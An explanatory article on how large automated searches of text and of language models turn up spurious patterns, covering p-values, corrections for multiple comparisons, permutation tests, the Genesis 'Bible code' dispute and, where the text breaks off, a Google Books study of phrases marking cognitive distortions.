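# Telling real patterns from spurious ones in automated analysis of text and of language models

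## How large searches produce patterns by chance

Automated text analysis uses computer programs to find regularities in bodies of writing too large for anyone to read. Linguists use it to trace how words enter and leave use over a century, and psychologists use it to find phrases that anxious people write more often than calm people do. More recently, researchers have used similar methods to search the numbers inside language models, the programs behind chatbots, for signs of grammar or factual knowledge. Such a search checks thousands or millions of candidates and returns the ones that stand out. Some candidates stand out in any data, including pure noise. A spurious pattern is present in the data but does not reflect the relation claimed for it. To recognise one, an analyst has to know what the same search would have returned if there had been nothing to find.

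### The p-value and what it leaves out

A psychologist with messages and anxiety questionnaire scores from several thousand people might want to know whether anxious people write the word "tired" more often. The null hypothesis is that use of the word is unrelated to the score. Even if that is true, the anxious half of the sample will almost never use the word exactly as often as the calm half, because people vary. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so a test of a true null hypothesis still yields a "significant" result about one time in twenty. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a relation that does exist.

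A p-value describes data in relation to a hypothesis and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true, a principle the American Statistical Association set out in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. This mistake is very common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, from students to clinicians and professional statisticians.

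A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference, which is called the effect size. Anxious people might use "tired" 40% more often than calm people, or 0.4% more often. A small p-value can come from a large effect or from a tiny effect in a great deal of data. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, illustrated this with supermarket receipts. A thousand shopping trips are enough to show that people who buy strawberries also tend to buy cream. With a billion trips, a test would probably find a "significant" link between cat food and shoe polish too, because some faint connection through weather, income or the day of the week nearly always exists. Text collections often contain millions or billions of words, so reporting that a difference is significant gives readers little information without the effect size.

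### Ten thousand words

Suppose the psychologist now tests every word in a vocabulary of 10,000, of which 100 are truly associated with anxiety. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, both common values, the test will on average detect 80 of the 100 real associations. It will also flag an average of 5% of the other 9,900 words, or 495. Of the resulting 575 "significant" words, 86% are false positives.

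Nobody has made an error here. Each of the 575 words has a p-value below 0.05, correctly computed. What ruins the list is the small proportion of candidates that were real to begin with. If π is that proportion and α the threshold, the share of false findings is roughly

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives a less extreme example with the same threshold and power. Of 100 possible correlations, 10 are real, and the analyst finds about 13, of which about 5 are false. The false share is 40% here and 86% in the psychologist's example entirely because π, the share of candidates that are real, is 10% here and 1% there. A program can add candidates very easily, and most of those it adds will not be real, so automated searches tend to have a low π and a high share of false findings.

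Searches of this size are routine. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues checked 24,530 words and phrases from the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers against each volunteer's age, gender and personality scores. If none of those words and phrases were related to conscientiousness, for example, a significance threshold of 0.05 would still have returned about 1,200 of them by chance. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used a far stricter threshold.

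The inside of a language model offers even more candidates. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are adjusted by training on a vast amount of text until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The arithmetic is divided into stages called layers. For each piece of the input text, a layer takes in a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and computes a new list for the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. In a model with 50 layers and 5,000 activations in each, someone looking for an activation that rises when a sentence is about medicine has 250,000 candidates to test. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 12,500 would pass by chance. In the same way, a brain scan analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests once found "activity" in a dead salmon.

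### Stricter thresholds

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The oldest remedy is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set of tests. If every null hypothesis is true, a test at significance level α avoids a false finding with probability 1 − α. If the tests are also independent, all m of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so the family-wise error rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α at 0.05, the rate is 9.8% for two tests and 18.5% for four. It first exceeds 50% at fourteen tests and reaches 99.4% at a hundred.

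The Bonferroni correction brings the rate back down to α by testing each of the m hypotheses at α/m. For the psychologist's 10,000 words, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000005. The correction needs no assumption about how the tests depend on one another, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate false positive probabilities, which is at most m times α/m, or α. However, the stricter threshold reduces the power to detect real associations. If the 100 real associations are all equally strong and the test statistic follows a normal curve, a test that would detect 80 of them at 0.05 would detect about 4 at the Bonferroni threshold.

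Controlling the family-wise error rate is too strict for many purposes. A researcher who wants a list of promising words to study further can accept some false findings, provided they are a small proportion of the list. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling that proportion instead. If R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones among them, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, which counts as zero when there are no findings. If every null hypothesis is true, any finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some of the effects tested are real, controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient than controlling the family-wise error rate.

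Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with (i/m) × q, where q is the false discovery rate to be tolerated. It finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit, then keeps that result and every result ranked before it. The example below applies the procedure to ten p-values with q = 0.1 and compares it with a Bonferroni correction at the same level and with no correction.

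| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | No correction (limit 0.1) | Bonferroni (limit 0.01) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | keep | drop | keep |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | keep | drop | keep |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.05 | keep | drop | drop |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | drop | drop | drop |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 | drop | drop | drop |
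| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | drop | drop | drop |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | drop | drop | drop |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | drop | drop | drop |

Five results survive without correction, two with Bonferroni, and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit slides because the procedure picks the longest list of results whose estimated share of false findings stays within q. A cutoff of 0.038 would let through at most 10 × 0.038 = 0.38 false findings on average. Four results lie at or below that cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.38/4, or 9.5%. A cutoff of 0.060 gives 0.6/5, or 12%, which exceeds q. The procedure would have kept the third result even if its p-value had been 0.035, above its own limit of 0.03, because the fourth passes.

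The choice between the two error rates can determine whether an important result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial had compared 15 outcomes and reported fewer deaths in hospital with one of the treatments, with a p-value of 0.0095. The Bonferroni correction at 0.05 sets the limit at 0.0033, which keeps three outcomes but excludes mortality. Their own procedure keeps those three and mortality as well.

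The 1995 proof covers independent tests, but outcomes measured on the same patients, as in that example, are hardly independent. Word counts aren't either, since people who write "hospital" tend to write "doctor". In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence, in which a higher value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. Words that replace one another, such as "soda" and "pop", can violate that condition. They also proved that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is enough under any dependence. Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) used this version across a large set of machine-learning experiments in *CleanML*. It is so strict that only the smallest of the ten p-values above survives (the divisor is about 2.9), one fewer than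 under Bonferroni.

The false discovery rate is an average over imagined repetitions of the study, so a particular list made at q = 0.1 may well be a quarter false. It also describes the list as a whole, so a journalist who picks the three most startling words from a list of two hundred has no guarantee about those three. In the psychologist's study, under the assumptions used above for Bonferroni, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05 would keep about 11 of the 100 real words, with perhaps one false word in every second study. That list would have a much smaller share of false words than the original 575, but it would still miss most of the real ones. Finding more of them requires more data. Yarkoni's earlier study of 406 bloggers had found 13 words associated with conscientiousness, while Schwartz and colleagues, with 75,000 people, found thousands even after a Bonferroni correction.

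### Null models, shuffling and held-out data

All these corrections depend on accurate p-values. With text, the p-values are often wrong, and a stricter threshold won't fix them. One can check them by running the analysis on a null model, a version of the data or system constructed without the claimed relation, and seeing whether the analysis still finds that relation.

Kilgarriff took 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large sample of modern British English, and split them at random into two piles. He then compared the frequency of each word in the two piles with the chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between counts. Although the split was random, very many words, including most of the common ones, differed "significantly". A measure of the difference that should have averaged 0.5 averaged 18.76 for the ten most frequent words. Kilgarriff concluded that language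 is never random, so with enough data a test will reject any null hypothesis about it.

That conclusion treats two different problems as one. Cat food and shoe polish may have a real but negligible connection, which a billion receipts would reveal. Two random piles of texts have no systematic difference to find, so if a test rejects the null hypothesis far more often than it should, the test is at fault. In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) traced the fault to the chi-squared test's assumption that every word occurs independently, when a novelist who has written "Matilda" once is likely to write it again. In the fiction they studied, "Matilda" is far more frequent in books by men than in books by women, with a chi-squared p-value below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only 5 of 409 texts, and a single novel accounts for all 408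 of the men's uses. Tests that treat each text as a single observation give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

To measure how common this problem is, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly split the fiction texts in half 500 times and tested 3,302 words at each split. Since there is no real difference between the halves, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.1 in about a tenth of the splits, below 0.01 in about a hundredth, and so on. The chi-squared test detectably deviated from this pattern for 57.6% of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio test, a popular alternative, did so for 65%. Three tests based on counts per text failed for between 3.6% and 4.8% of the words, mainly rare words or words concentrated in a few texts. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the chi-squared and log-likelihood ratio tests, because they also rank the words in the wrong order.

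A permutation test builds the null model from the data. The psychologist shuffles the anxiety scores among the people, so that each person's messages are paired with someone else's score, and repeats the entire analysis. Any association in the shuffled data is due to chance. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the proportion that produced an association at least as strong as the real one. The idea goes back to the randomization test that Ronald Fisher devised for experiments. It suits large searches well if the psychologist records the strongest association among all 10,000 words at each shuffle and compares the strongest real one with those records. This accounts for the number of tests and also for the dependence between words, because shuffling the scores leaves each person's vocabulary intact. Testing each word separately would require many more shuffles, since it takes about 200,000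 to get a p-value as low as the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005.

Shuffling assumes that, under the null hypothesis, any score could equally well have gone with any person. This is false if some people appear in the data several times under different names. The assumption can also be hard to interpret for published texts. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, points out that tests on collections of text usually treat each collection as a sample from an imaginary larger population, such as everything a given author could have written.

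Held-out data offer a more direct check. The analyst searches one part of the data, then tests only what the search found on the rest. Suppose the psychologist tests the 575 words on a second sample of the same size. At a threshold of 0.05, about 64 of the 80 real words and 25 of the 495 false ones pass again, so the false share drops from 86% to 28%. The list is much better but still bad, because the second round runs 575 tests and needs its own correction for multiple comparisons. Splitting a fixed amount of data also reduces power. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a test's power falls from 0.99 on the full data to 0.87 on each half, and requiring a significant result on both halves finds the real difference only 76% of the time.

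### Four ways to be spurious

A multiple-comparison correction can deal only with spurious patterns that arise by chance among many tests, and only if the analyst counts all the tests. Some statisticians think that even these patterns need no correction. Three other sources produce spurious patterns that may pass any correction.

Analytic flexibility can also produce false findings. A psychologist studying anxiety and the word "tired" must decide which spellings to count, whether to drop people who wrote very little, and where to draw the line between anxious and calm. Each choice may be reasonable, but if the psychologist would have chosen differently had the data looked different, the p-value is too small, even if they ran only one test. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that p-values cannot be interpreted properly when results guide the choice of what to present and readers do not know it. Zhao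 and colleagues make a similar point about exploring data through charts. A user who acts on what three charts seem to show and then runs one formal test has in effect run four, which raises the risk of a false finding from 5% to 18.5%. A Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, which nobody knows when the choices depend on the data. Fixing every choice in advance avoids the problem, as does testing the finished analysis once on held-out data.

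A pattern can also be an artifact of the data or the measuring tool. If a scanner misreads one letter in old typefaces, spelling will appear to change when printers changed their type. A test that ignores how words bunch together will find differences even between groups of novels chosen at random. Held-out data don't protect against a scanning error if they went through the same scanner, and adding more data makes the problem worse because the artifact recurs and the p-value shrinks. A null model, such as the random groups of novels, can expose a flaw in the method, but someone has to look at the pages to find a scanning error.

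The last possibility is that the association is real but is not the relation claimed. Schwartz and colleagues found that people who mention basketball, snowboarding, church or meetings tend to be emotionally stable, and suggested that an active life may make people more stable. They controlled for age and gender, but health or money could still influence both the activities and the stability. Even a very strict significance threshold cannot rule that out.

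Large searches also produce chance patterns in studies of language models. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions to raise its score on a set of tasks. They ran 60 tests, each pairing one kind of edit with one kind of task. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would give about three, and two remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests. One of the two linked edits telling the model to monitor its own reasoning with a gain of about six percentage points on tasks that require a sequence of steps. The edits may not have caused this gain because, as Gong and Wen note, the programs tend to add such instructions after seeing failures. The edit therefore often follows a version that did badly, and scores might have recovered without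 it. Gong and Wen adjusted for what they could measure and call the result an association. Adding the instruction to randomly chosen versions would test whether it has an effect.

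## Hidden words in the Hebrew text of Genesis

An analyst can correct for multiple comparisons, shuffle the data a million times and check the method on control texts, and still report a spurious pattern if someone was free to choose what went into the data. The best-documented example is an experiment on the Book of Genesis. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) reported that the names of famous rabbis are hidden in the Hebrew text close to their dates of birth or death, and calculated that chance would produce a pattern this strong about once in 60,000 attempts. The rabbis lived many centuries after Genesis was written, so a real relation would be close to a miracle. The result baffled the referees of the journal *Statistical Science*, whose editor published the paper as a "challenging puzzle". Three years later Michael Drosnin reprinted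 it in *The Bible Code*, a bestseller in many languages.

### Words at equal intervals

An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled by letters at equal intervals in a text, ignoring spaces. In "any red apricot", the letters at positions 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1 spell "tiara". The interval is called the skip, and it can be negative, as it is here (−3), when the word runs backward through the text. Genesis has 78,064 letters, enough for about 1.5 billion five-letter sequences, and many of them are bound to spell something, as they would in any long text. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) found "mail" close to "bombs" in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber. Dates turn up this way too, because Hebrew can write them entirely in letters.

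Finding the names and dates in Genesis therefore proves nothing, and Witztum and colleagues did not say that it did. They tested whether a rabbi's names lay closer to that rabbi's own dates than to other people's. To measure closeness, they wound the text around an imaginary cylinder, so that letters far apart in the text could lie side by side on neighbouring turns. On a cylinder with 50 letters to a turn, a word with a skip of 50 runs straight down a column. For each pair of sequences, they combined the distance between successive letters in each sequence with the shortest distance between the two sequences. They did this for 20 cylinder sizes and added up the results for all the sequences of the two words within a limit on the skip. Sequences counted for more if their skip was the smallest for that word over a long stretch of text.

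The total depends on how long the words are and how common their letters are, so it means little by itself. They compared it with the totals for near misses, in which each of a word's last three intervals may be up to two places too long or too short. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 patterns, including equal spacing. The distance between two words is the proportion of these patterns that score at least as well as equal spacing. It runs from 1/125, when equal spacing scores better than every near miss, to 1. The near misses serve as a null model because nobody expects a message in slightly uneven intervals.

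### A million shuffles

The researchers took the rabbis from an encyclopedia. Their first list had 34 rabbis with entries of at least three columns. When the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a new experiment on different people, they made a second list of 32 rabbis with entries of one and a half to three columns. The published result comes from the second list alone. In principle, this list is held-out data, because the researchers had already fixed their rules on the first.

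Each rabbi on the second list has between one and eleven names, including nicknames and acronyms like "Rambam" for Maimonides. Each date has up to six written forms. This produces about 300 name-date pairs, and somewhat more than half of them have a measurable distance. Witztum and colleagues summarised these distances with two statistics. One depends on how many distances are 0.2 or less, and the other on the product of all the distances. They calculated both again after leaving out names that consist of "Rabbi" and a first name, which made four statistics in total.

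For the permutation test, they calculated each of the four statistics with every rabbi matched to the right dates, then recalculated them for 999,999 random assignments of the dates to the rabbis. (There are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to assign 32 sets of dates, too many to try.) Among the million results for each statistic, the true matching ranked 453rd, 5th, 570th and 4th. They reasoned that if the names and dates were unrelated, any rank would be equally likely, so the probability of coming 4th or better would be 4 in a million, or 0.000004. They multiplied this smallest value by four, as a Bonferroni correction for the four statistics, which gives 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500.

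They also ran the test on six control texts: the Book of Isaiah, the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, and four scrambled versions of Genesis. The best rank in any of them was about 212,000th out of a million. McKay and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic by repeating the test with 200 million shuffles. Their smallest value was 0.00000068, an even stronger result than the published one.

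### What the test took for granted

McKay and colleagues found two gaps between this p-value and the claim about Genesis. One is that the null hypothesis treats every matching of rabbis to dates as equally likely to rank first. This is false once the word list is fixed, though it may be reasonable before anyone has seen the names and dates. Distances that share a name tend to be correlated because they depend on where the same few sequences lie, so how much the statistics vary by chance depends on how many pairs a matching produces. A rabbi with ten names contributes up to 60 pairs when matched with a date that has six written forms, but at most ten when matched with a date that has one. The true matching produces more pairs than about 98% of the shuffles, for reasons unrelated to the text.

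They compared this to a long jump competition on a gusty day. Every athlete has the same chance of a helpful wind, so the competition is fair in one sense, but the wind may still decide who wins. They could not work out how much this effect contributed and did not offer it as the explanation. Diaconis had proposed a test that largely avoids the problem by using a single combined distance for each rabbi and each set of dates, and it gives results hundreds of times weaker.

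The more serious gap is that a permutation test does not account for how the names were chosen. As a simplified example, suppose there are 150 independent distances, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30 of them are 0.2 or less. Suppose also that each name has two legitimate spellings, and whoever compiles the list always uses the one with the shorter distance. The chance that a distance is 0.2 or less rises from 20% to 36%, and the expected number rises from 30 to 54. Without this selection, a count of 54 or more would occur about four times in a million.

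Shuffling doesn't protect against a compiler choosing spellings to fit the dates, because it separates each name from the date for which the compiler chose its spelling. The true matching then stands out from the shuffled ones. The p-value is correct, in that the names are closer to their own dates than chance would explain, but the compiler's choices made them closer. Control texts don't expose the problem either. A spelling chosen for its position in Genesis has no advantage in Isaiah, so Isaiah gives the kind of unremarkable result that Witztum and colleagues reported.

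Very few choices would have been needed to produce the result. When McKay and colleagues removed the four rabbis who contribute most, the significance level went from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One name out of about a hundred accounts for a factor of 10, and the five most influential names together account for a factor of 860. None of these rabbis or names is especially important historically.

Witztum and colleagues also had a choice of date forms. They used three ways of writing the day and month, but Hebrew has at least five others. McKay and colleagues tested each form separately. The table gives the smallest of the four permutation values, before multiplication by four. A hyphen marks a Hebrew prefix.

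| Form of the date | Used in 1994? | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | yes | 0.17 | 0.000017 |
| in-1 May | yes | 0.000008 | 0.0088 |
| 1 in-May | yes | 0.0061 | 0.0088 |
| in-1 in-May | no | 0.068 | 0.43 |
| 1 of-May | no | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| in-1 of-May | no | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 1 of May | no | 0.71 | 0.046 |
| in-1 of May | no | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| As printed in the encyclopedia | partly | 0.071 | 0.28 |

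Each of the three forms the researchers used does very well on at least one list, and none of the other five does. It is also odd that the plainest form, "1 May", is by far the best on the second list but fails on the first. The researchers chose their three forms before they compiled the second list, so their choice of forms cannot by itself explain that list's success. But names selected because they lie close to dates in those three forms would have no advantage with the other five, and the table shows this pattern.

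### A code in *War and Peace*

The names allowed far more freedom of choice than the dates. Rabbinical literature may refer to one man by his first name, his surname, an acronym or the title of his book, often with several spellings of each, and the 1994 lists contain fewer than half of the names in use. To test whether this freedom could produce the published result, Bar-Natan and McKay drew up a rival list for the 32 rabbis. They kept 83 of the original names, deleted 20 and added 29. Many of the changes replaced one accepted spelling with another, as with the surname Horowitz. With about a quarter of the names changed, the rival list gives a significance level of one in a million in the first 78,064 letters of the Hebrew *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis.

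The two mathematicians said that they chose their names to get this result. Their demonstration proves that the freedom to choose names was enough to produce it, provided that their list is about as good as the original. Witztum (1998), in *A Refutation Refuted*, denied that it is. He said the original names followed rules that Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, had set before compiling the first list. For example, Havlin accepted only names that people pronounce, not abbreviations that exist only in writing. Witztum said the rival list broke these rules, and he called eight of its names complete fabrications.

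McKay and colleagues answered that Havlin had set out most of the rules only in 1996, nine or ten years after compiling the lists, and that the lists do not follow them consistently. Menachem Cohen (1997), a professor in the Bible department at Bar-Ilan University, reached a similar view in a letter to Bar-Natan. Havlin had rejected "the Beit Yosef", one of the most common names for Rabbi Yosef Caro, because he considered the definite article bad Hebrew, yet he had accepted other names that Cohen thought broke the same rule. Witztum replied that in those names the letter is part of an acronym, not an article. Cohen saw no essential difference in quality between Havlin's list and Bar-Natan and McKay's. Bar-Natan and McKay then revised their list to meet Witztum's criticisms. The revised list was closer to Havlin's, but it did even better in *War and Peace*.

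Witztum's better argument is that even arbitrary and inconsistent choices cannot bias the result if the person making them does not know which names will succeed. He maintained that Havlin did not know. The statistical point is correct, which leaves the historical question of who chose the names and what they knew. The critics' paper *Concerning Witztum's response to our article* quotes a statement by Havlin that both lists rested on personal judgement and on searches of the Responsa database, a computer archive of rabbinical writings. The critics doubted this, partly because the second list gives a date of death for Rabbi Yaacov Beirav that no expert should have accepted. The date is weak evidence against Havlin's statement, which concerns the names and not the dates.

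Other evidence is harder to dismiss. McKay and colleagues found that the earliest documents do not credit Havlin with the lists. In a lecture from about 1985, Rips said of the names, "We simply took every possible variant that we considered reasonable." Havlin's statement also describes filling in spaces left for "Rabbi X" and for other names. According to the critics' web page *Citations*, such a ready-made table would have forced Havlin to write "Rabbi" rather than the equally good "Rav", a choice that was very important for the first list. The 1994 paper mentions only that Havlin provided the names based on a computer search. Witztum and Rips later conceded that readers might misinterpret this, according to the lecture slides *The Rabbis Experiment*.

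Witztum also offered a calculation in Havlin's defence. Havlin's statement mentions some names that were left off the list by oversight or for reasons since forgotten. Seven of these are of the right length and occur in Genesis as equidistant sequences. Adding them strengthens the result to a permutation value of less than 1 in 5.5 million. This is good evidence that nobody left out those seven names to improve the result, but it does not show how the hundred or so names on the list were chosen.

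### Changing one thing at a time

Because there was no record of how the names were chosen, McKay and colleagues looked for signs of selection in the result. The 1994 method involves dozens of choices that could reasonably have been made differently, and they changed these one at a time. They reasoned that someone who selects names that do well under one distance formula will include some that do less well under another. The original formula will then look best even if nobody considered a different one, and McKay and colleagues did not suspect Witztum and colleagues of having tried all the alternatives.

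Nearly all the changes weakened the result. None of 67 other ways to combine the three distances improved the permutation test on either list. Leaving out an obsolete way of writing the 15th and 16th of the month made the second list's permutation value about five times weaker, and using only the month names found in the Bible made it 2,800 times weaker. There were exceptions, such as halving the number of cylinder sizes, which strengthened the second list's result fivefold.

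Witztum and colleagues limited the skip so that each word would have about ten sequences on average, and wrote that they did so only to save computing time. If that were the only reason, other limits should have worked about as well. On the second list, a limit of five sequences weakens the permutation value by a factor of about 20, and a limit of 20 sequences weakens it by a factor of 7. McKay and colleagues then ran the test on only the sequences that the higher limit adds, which act as held-out data. No permutation value on either list was below 0.34. A code that favours short skips could explain these results, but only if it stopped very close to a limit that the researchers had chosen for convenience.

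Regression to the mean could explain why variations weakened the result even if nobody selected the names, but only if the code is not real. If an inspector tests 100 schools twice, the schools that did best the first time will on average do worse the second time, because luck helped to put them at the top. A very low p-value is also an extreme result, so variations should tend to weaken it. McKay and colleagues agreed that this would happen if the result were a fluke. If the code were real, however, the low p-value would reflect a property of Genesis, and a harmless change to the formula would be about as likely to strengthen the result as to weaken it.

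This argument is not conclusive. Researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, so even a published measurement of a real effect often owes something to luck. The variations also overlap, so McKay and colleagues did not try to calculate how improbable the overall pattern was. Witztum objected that variations also tend to weaken results from lists that nobody accuses the critics of tuning. McKay replied in *The Analysis of Variations* that the tendency is much weaker there and that luck can explain it. But McKay also accepted that a biased choice of names might not fully account for the pattern. He suggested that the researchers may have adjusted the measure of success too, since its definition differs between their early papers and their later program. The study of variations therefore gives better evidence that the result is fragile than for any particular explanation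 of the fragility.

The results for the two lists are close enough to suggest that someone adjusted something. In the early papers, the statistic based on the product of the distances was 1.29 billionths for the first list and 1.15 billionths for the second. When McKay and colleagues randomly divided the same 66 rabbis into groups of 34 and 32, the two values typically differed by a factor of about 700, and they were as close as the original pair in less than 1% of the divisions. Even a real code would give no reason to expect such a close match, but one might expect it if someone had worked on the second list until it did as well as the first. McKay and colleagues were cautious about this result because they noticed the match before they thought of testing it.

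They also altered the text. Inserting or deleting one letter destroys every equidistant sequence that spans it. Deleting ten letters at random weakened the second list's result by an average factor of 4,000, and deleting 50 eliminated it. The researchers had used a printed edition from 1962. The oldest surviving fragments of Genesis, among the Dead Sea Scrolls, differ from the modern text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. Even at the lower rate, the whole book would differ by about 65 letters, and scribes had already been copying Genesis for centuries before those scrolls. Additions and deletions partly cancel out, so real differences do less damage than deletions alone, but a code that the original author put into Genesis would still have had very little chance of surviving.

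### Names from another historian

If the choice of names produced the result, it should disappear when an expert with no stake in it chooses them. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University, to write down names for the 32 rabbis without looking at the published lists. The smallest of the four permutation values was 0.233. For 26 rabbis whom nobody had used before, it was 0.404. They then re-enacted the second experiment by having Emanuel study the spelling rules and names of the first list and follow the same practices for the 33 rabbis who meet the criteria for the second. The smallest value was 0.254. Multiplying by four, as in the 1994 paper, raises 0.233 to 0.93 and the other two values to the maximum of 1.

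Emanuel had used the definite article less often than the first list does and had sometimes shortened "Rabbi" to one letter. McKay and colleagues pointed this out, and Emanuel changed some of the names. These few spelling changes, made at the request of people who did not believe in the code, lowered the smallest value by a factor of 15, to 0.017. Multiplied by four, it was 0.066, still about 4,000 times weaker than the original result. McKay and colleagues acknowledged that their intervention made the revised list less independent than the one before it.

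Witztum replied that Emanuel had simply supplied fewer names, and that these did about as well as a random selection of the same size from the original list. McKay and Kalai responded in *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment* by comparing Emanuel's names with the names on the original list that Emanuel had not chosen. The two sets are about the same size, but Emanuel's performed 250 times worse. An expert who lists only a few names will tend to pick well-known ones. These should do at least as well as obscure names if the code is real, but worse if someone selected the names to produce the result, because obscure names offer more choice.

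They also reported that Witztum had tried several times to persuade Emanuel to change spellings or add names. In one of the calculations, Witztum spelled the surname Ayash with one letter *yud*, which gives a better result in Genesis. Emanuel had used two and still thought two correct. McKay and Kalai suggested that similar conversations with Havlin could explain the entire original result, though they had no record of any. Their suggestion does not require anyone to have cheated, because a researcher who questions an expert's spelling only when it does badly will bias the list, even if every correction is defensible.

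### The Hebrew University committee

In 1996 a committee at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem began to examine a related claim by Harold Gans, who had also reported a strong result after replacing the rabbis' dates with the places where they were born or died. The game theorist Robert Aumann chaired the committee, whose members included both Rips and Bar-Natan. They designed two experiments on 66 rabbis, one that followed Gans's procedure as closely as possible and one with a new design. *The Gans Report* (Bar-Natan 2002) describes how they guarded against bias. Hillel Furstenberg, whom the other members considered the most objective, selected outside experts to supply the place names. The other members did not know who the experts were, and the experts did not know how their data would be analysed.

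The experiment with the new design ranked 463,406th out of a million, and the one modelled on Gans's ranked 578,075th. Both ranks are close to the middle, where one would expect unrelated names and places to fall. McKay did the calculations, and Witztum confirmed them to within sampling error. Aumann and Furstenberg (2004), in *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results*, reported that both tests failed to confirm the code.

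Not everyone accepted this. *Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*, by Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, contains four opinions, two on each side. Isaak Lapides, the committee member who refused to sign the report, listed dozens of errors and departures from the protocol. One expert had looked up the wrong rabbi, Shalom Shabazi instead of Shalom Sharabi, and others had received oral instructions when the protocol required written ones. Witztum argued that no one could conclude anything about Genesis from data this poor, and that the newly designed experiment, once corrected, supports the code. Aumann conceded that some of the data were wrong but answered that the committee had allowed for human error in its design. Errors can hide a weak effect, but correcting the lists after the results are known would restore the freedom of choice that the committee had tried to remove.

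Aumann had followed the research for almost twenty years and had long considered the case for the code ironclad. McKay and colleagues persuaded him that someone could have manipulated the data, but not that anyone had. After the committee's experiments, he returned to the view that the code was improbable and decided that the data involved too many judgement calls to support any scientific conclusion. Furstenberg thought that no test could refute the hypothesis outright, because nobody knows which facts a divine author would encode or how that author would spell them.

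## Trends in word counts: Google Books and Google Flu Trends

In the Genesis experiment, the result could depend on a few spellings. Counts from millions of books are much more robust. If a set of phrases becomes steadily more common across nine million books, chance is very unlikely to explain the trend, and swapping a few phrases for others will change little. The trend can still mislead, because the later books may be of a different kind from the earlier ones. It is also easy to attribute it to the wrong cause, since almost any two things that rise over time will seem related.

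### Distorted thinking in 14 million books

Cognitive distortions are habits of thought, common in depression, that make people see themselves and the future inaccurately and too negatively. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, asked whether societies can fall into such habits. They counted 241 short English phrases that mark twelve kinds of distortion, along with 435 Spanish and 296 German equivalents. According to the blog post *Global Catastrophizing* (2021), "everyone knows" marks mind-reading, "you always" marks overgeneralising and "will never end" marks catastrophising. A panel of psychologists had accepted each English phrase by unanimous vote, according to *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, a later study that applies the same list to Reddit and Bluesky posts.

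The phrases are short and common by design. "I am a" counts as labelling whether the next word is "loser" or "lady", and the list even includes "will be". Earlier research had found that people with depression use these phrases more than a random sample of people does, so the list does measure something about individuals.

The counts came from Google Books, a collection of digitized books for which Google publishes yearly frequencies of words and phrases. Bollen and colleagues used about 9 million books from the United States, 3.8 million in German and 1.7 million in Spanish, covering 1895 to 2019. They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which approximates the number of sentences. They then converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that phrase's average over the whole period, and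 took the median across phrases.

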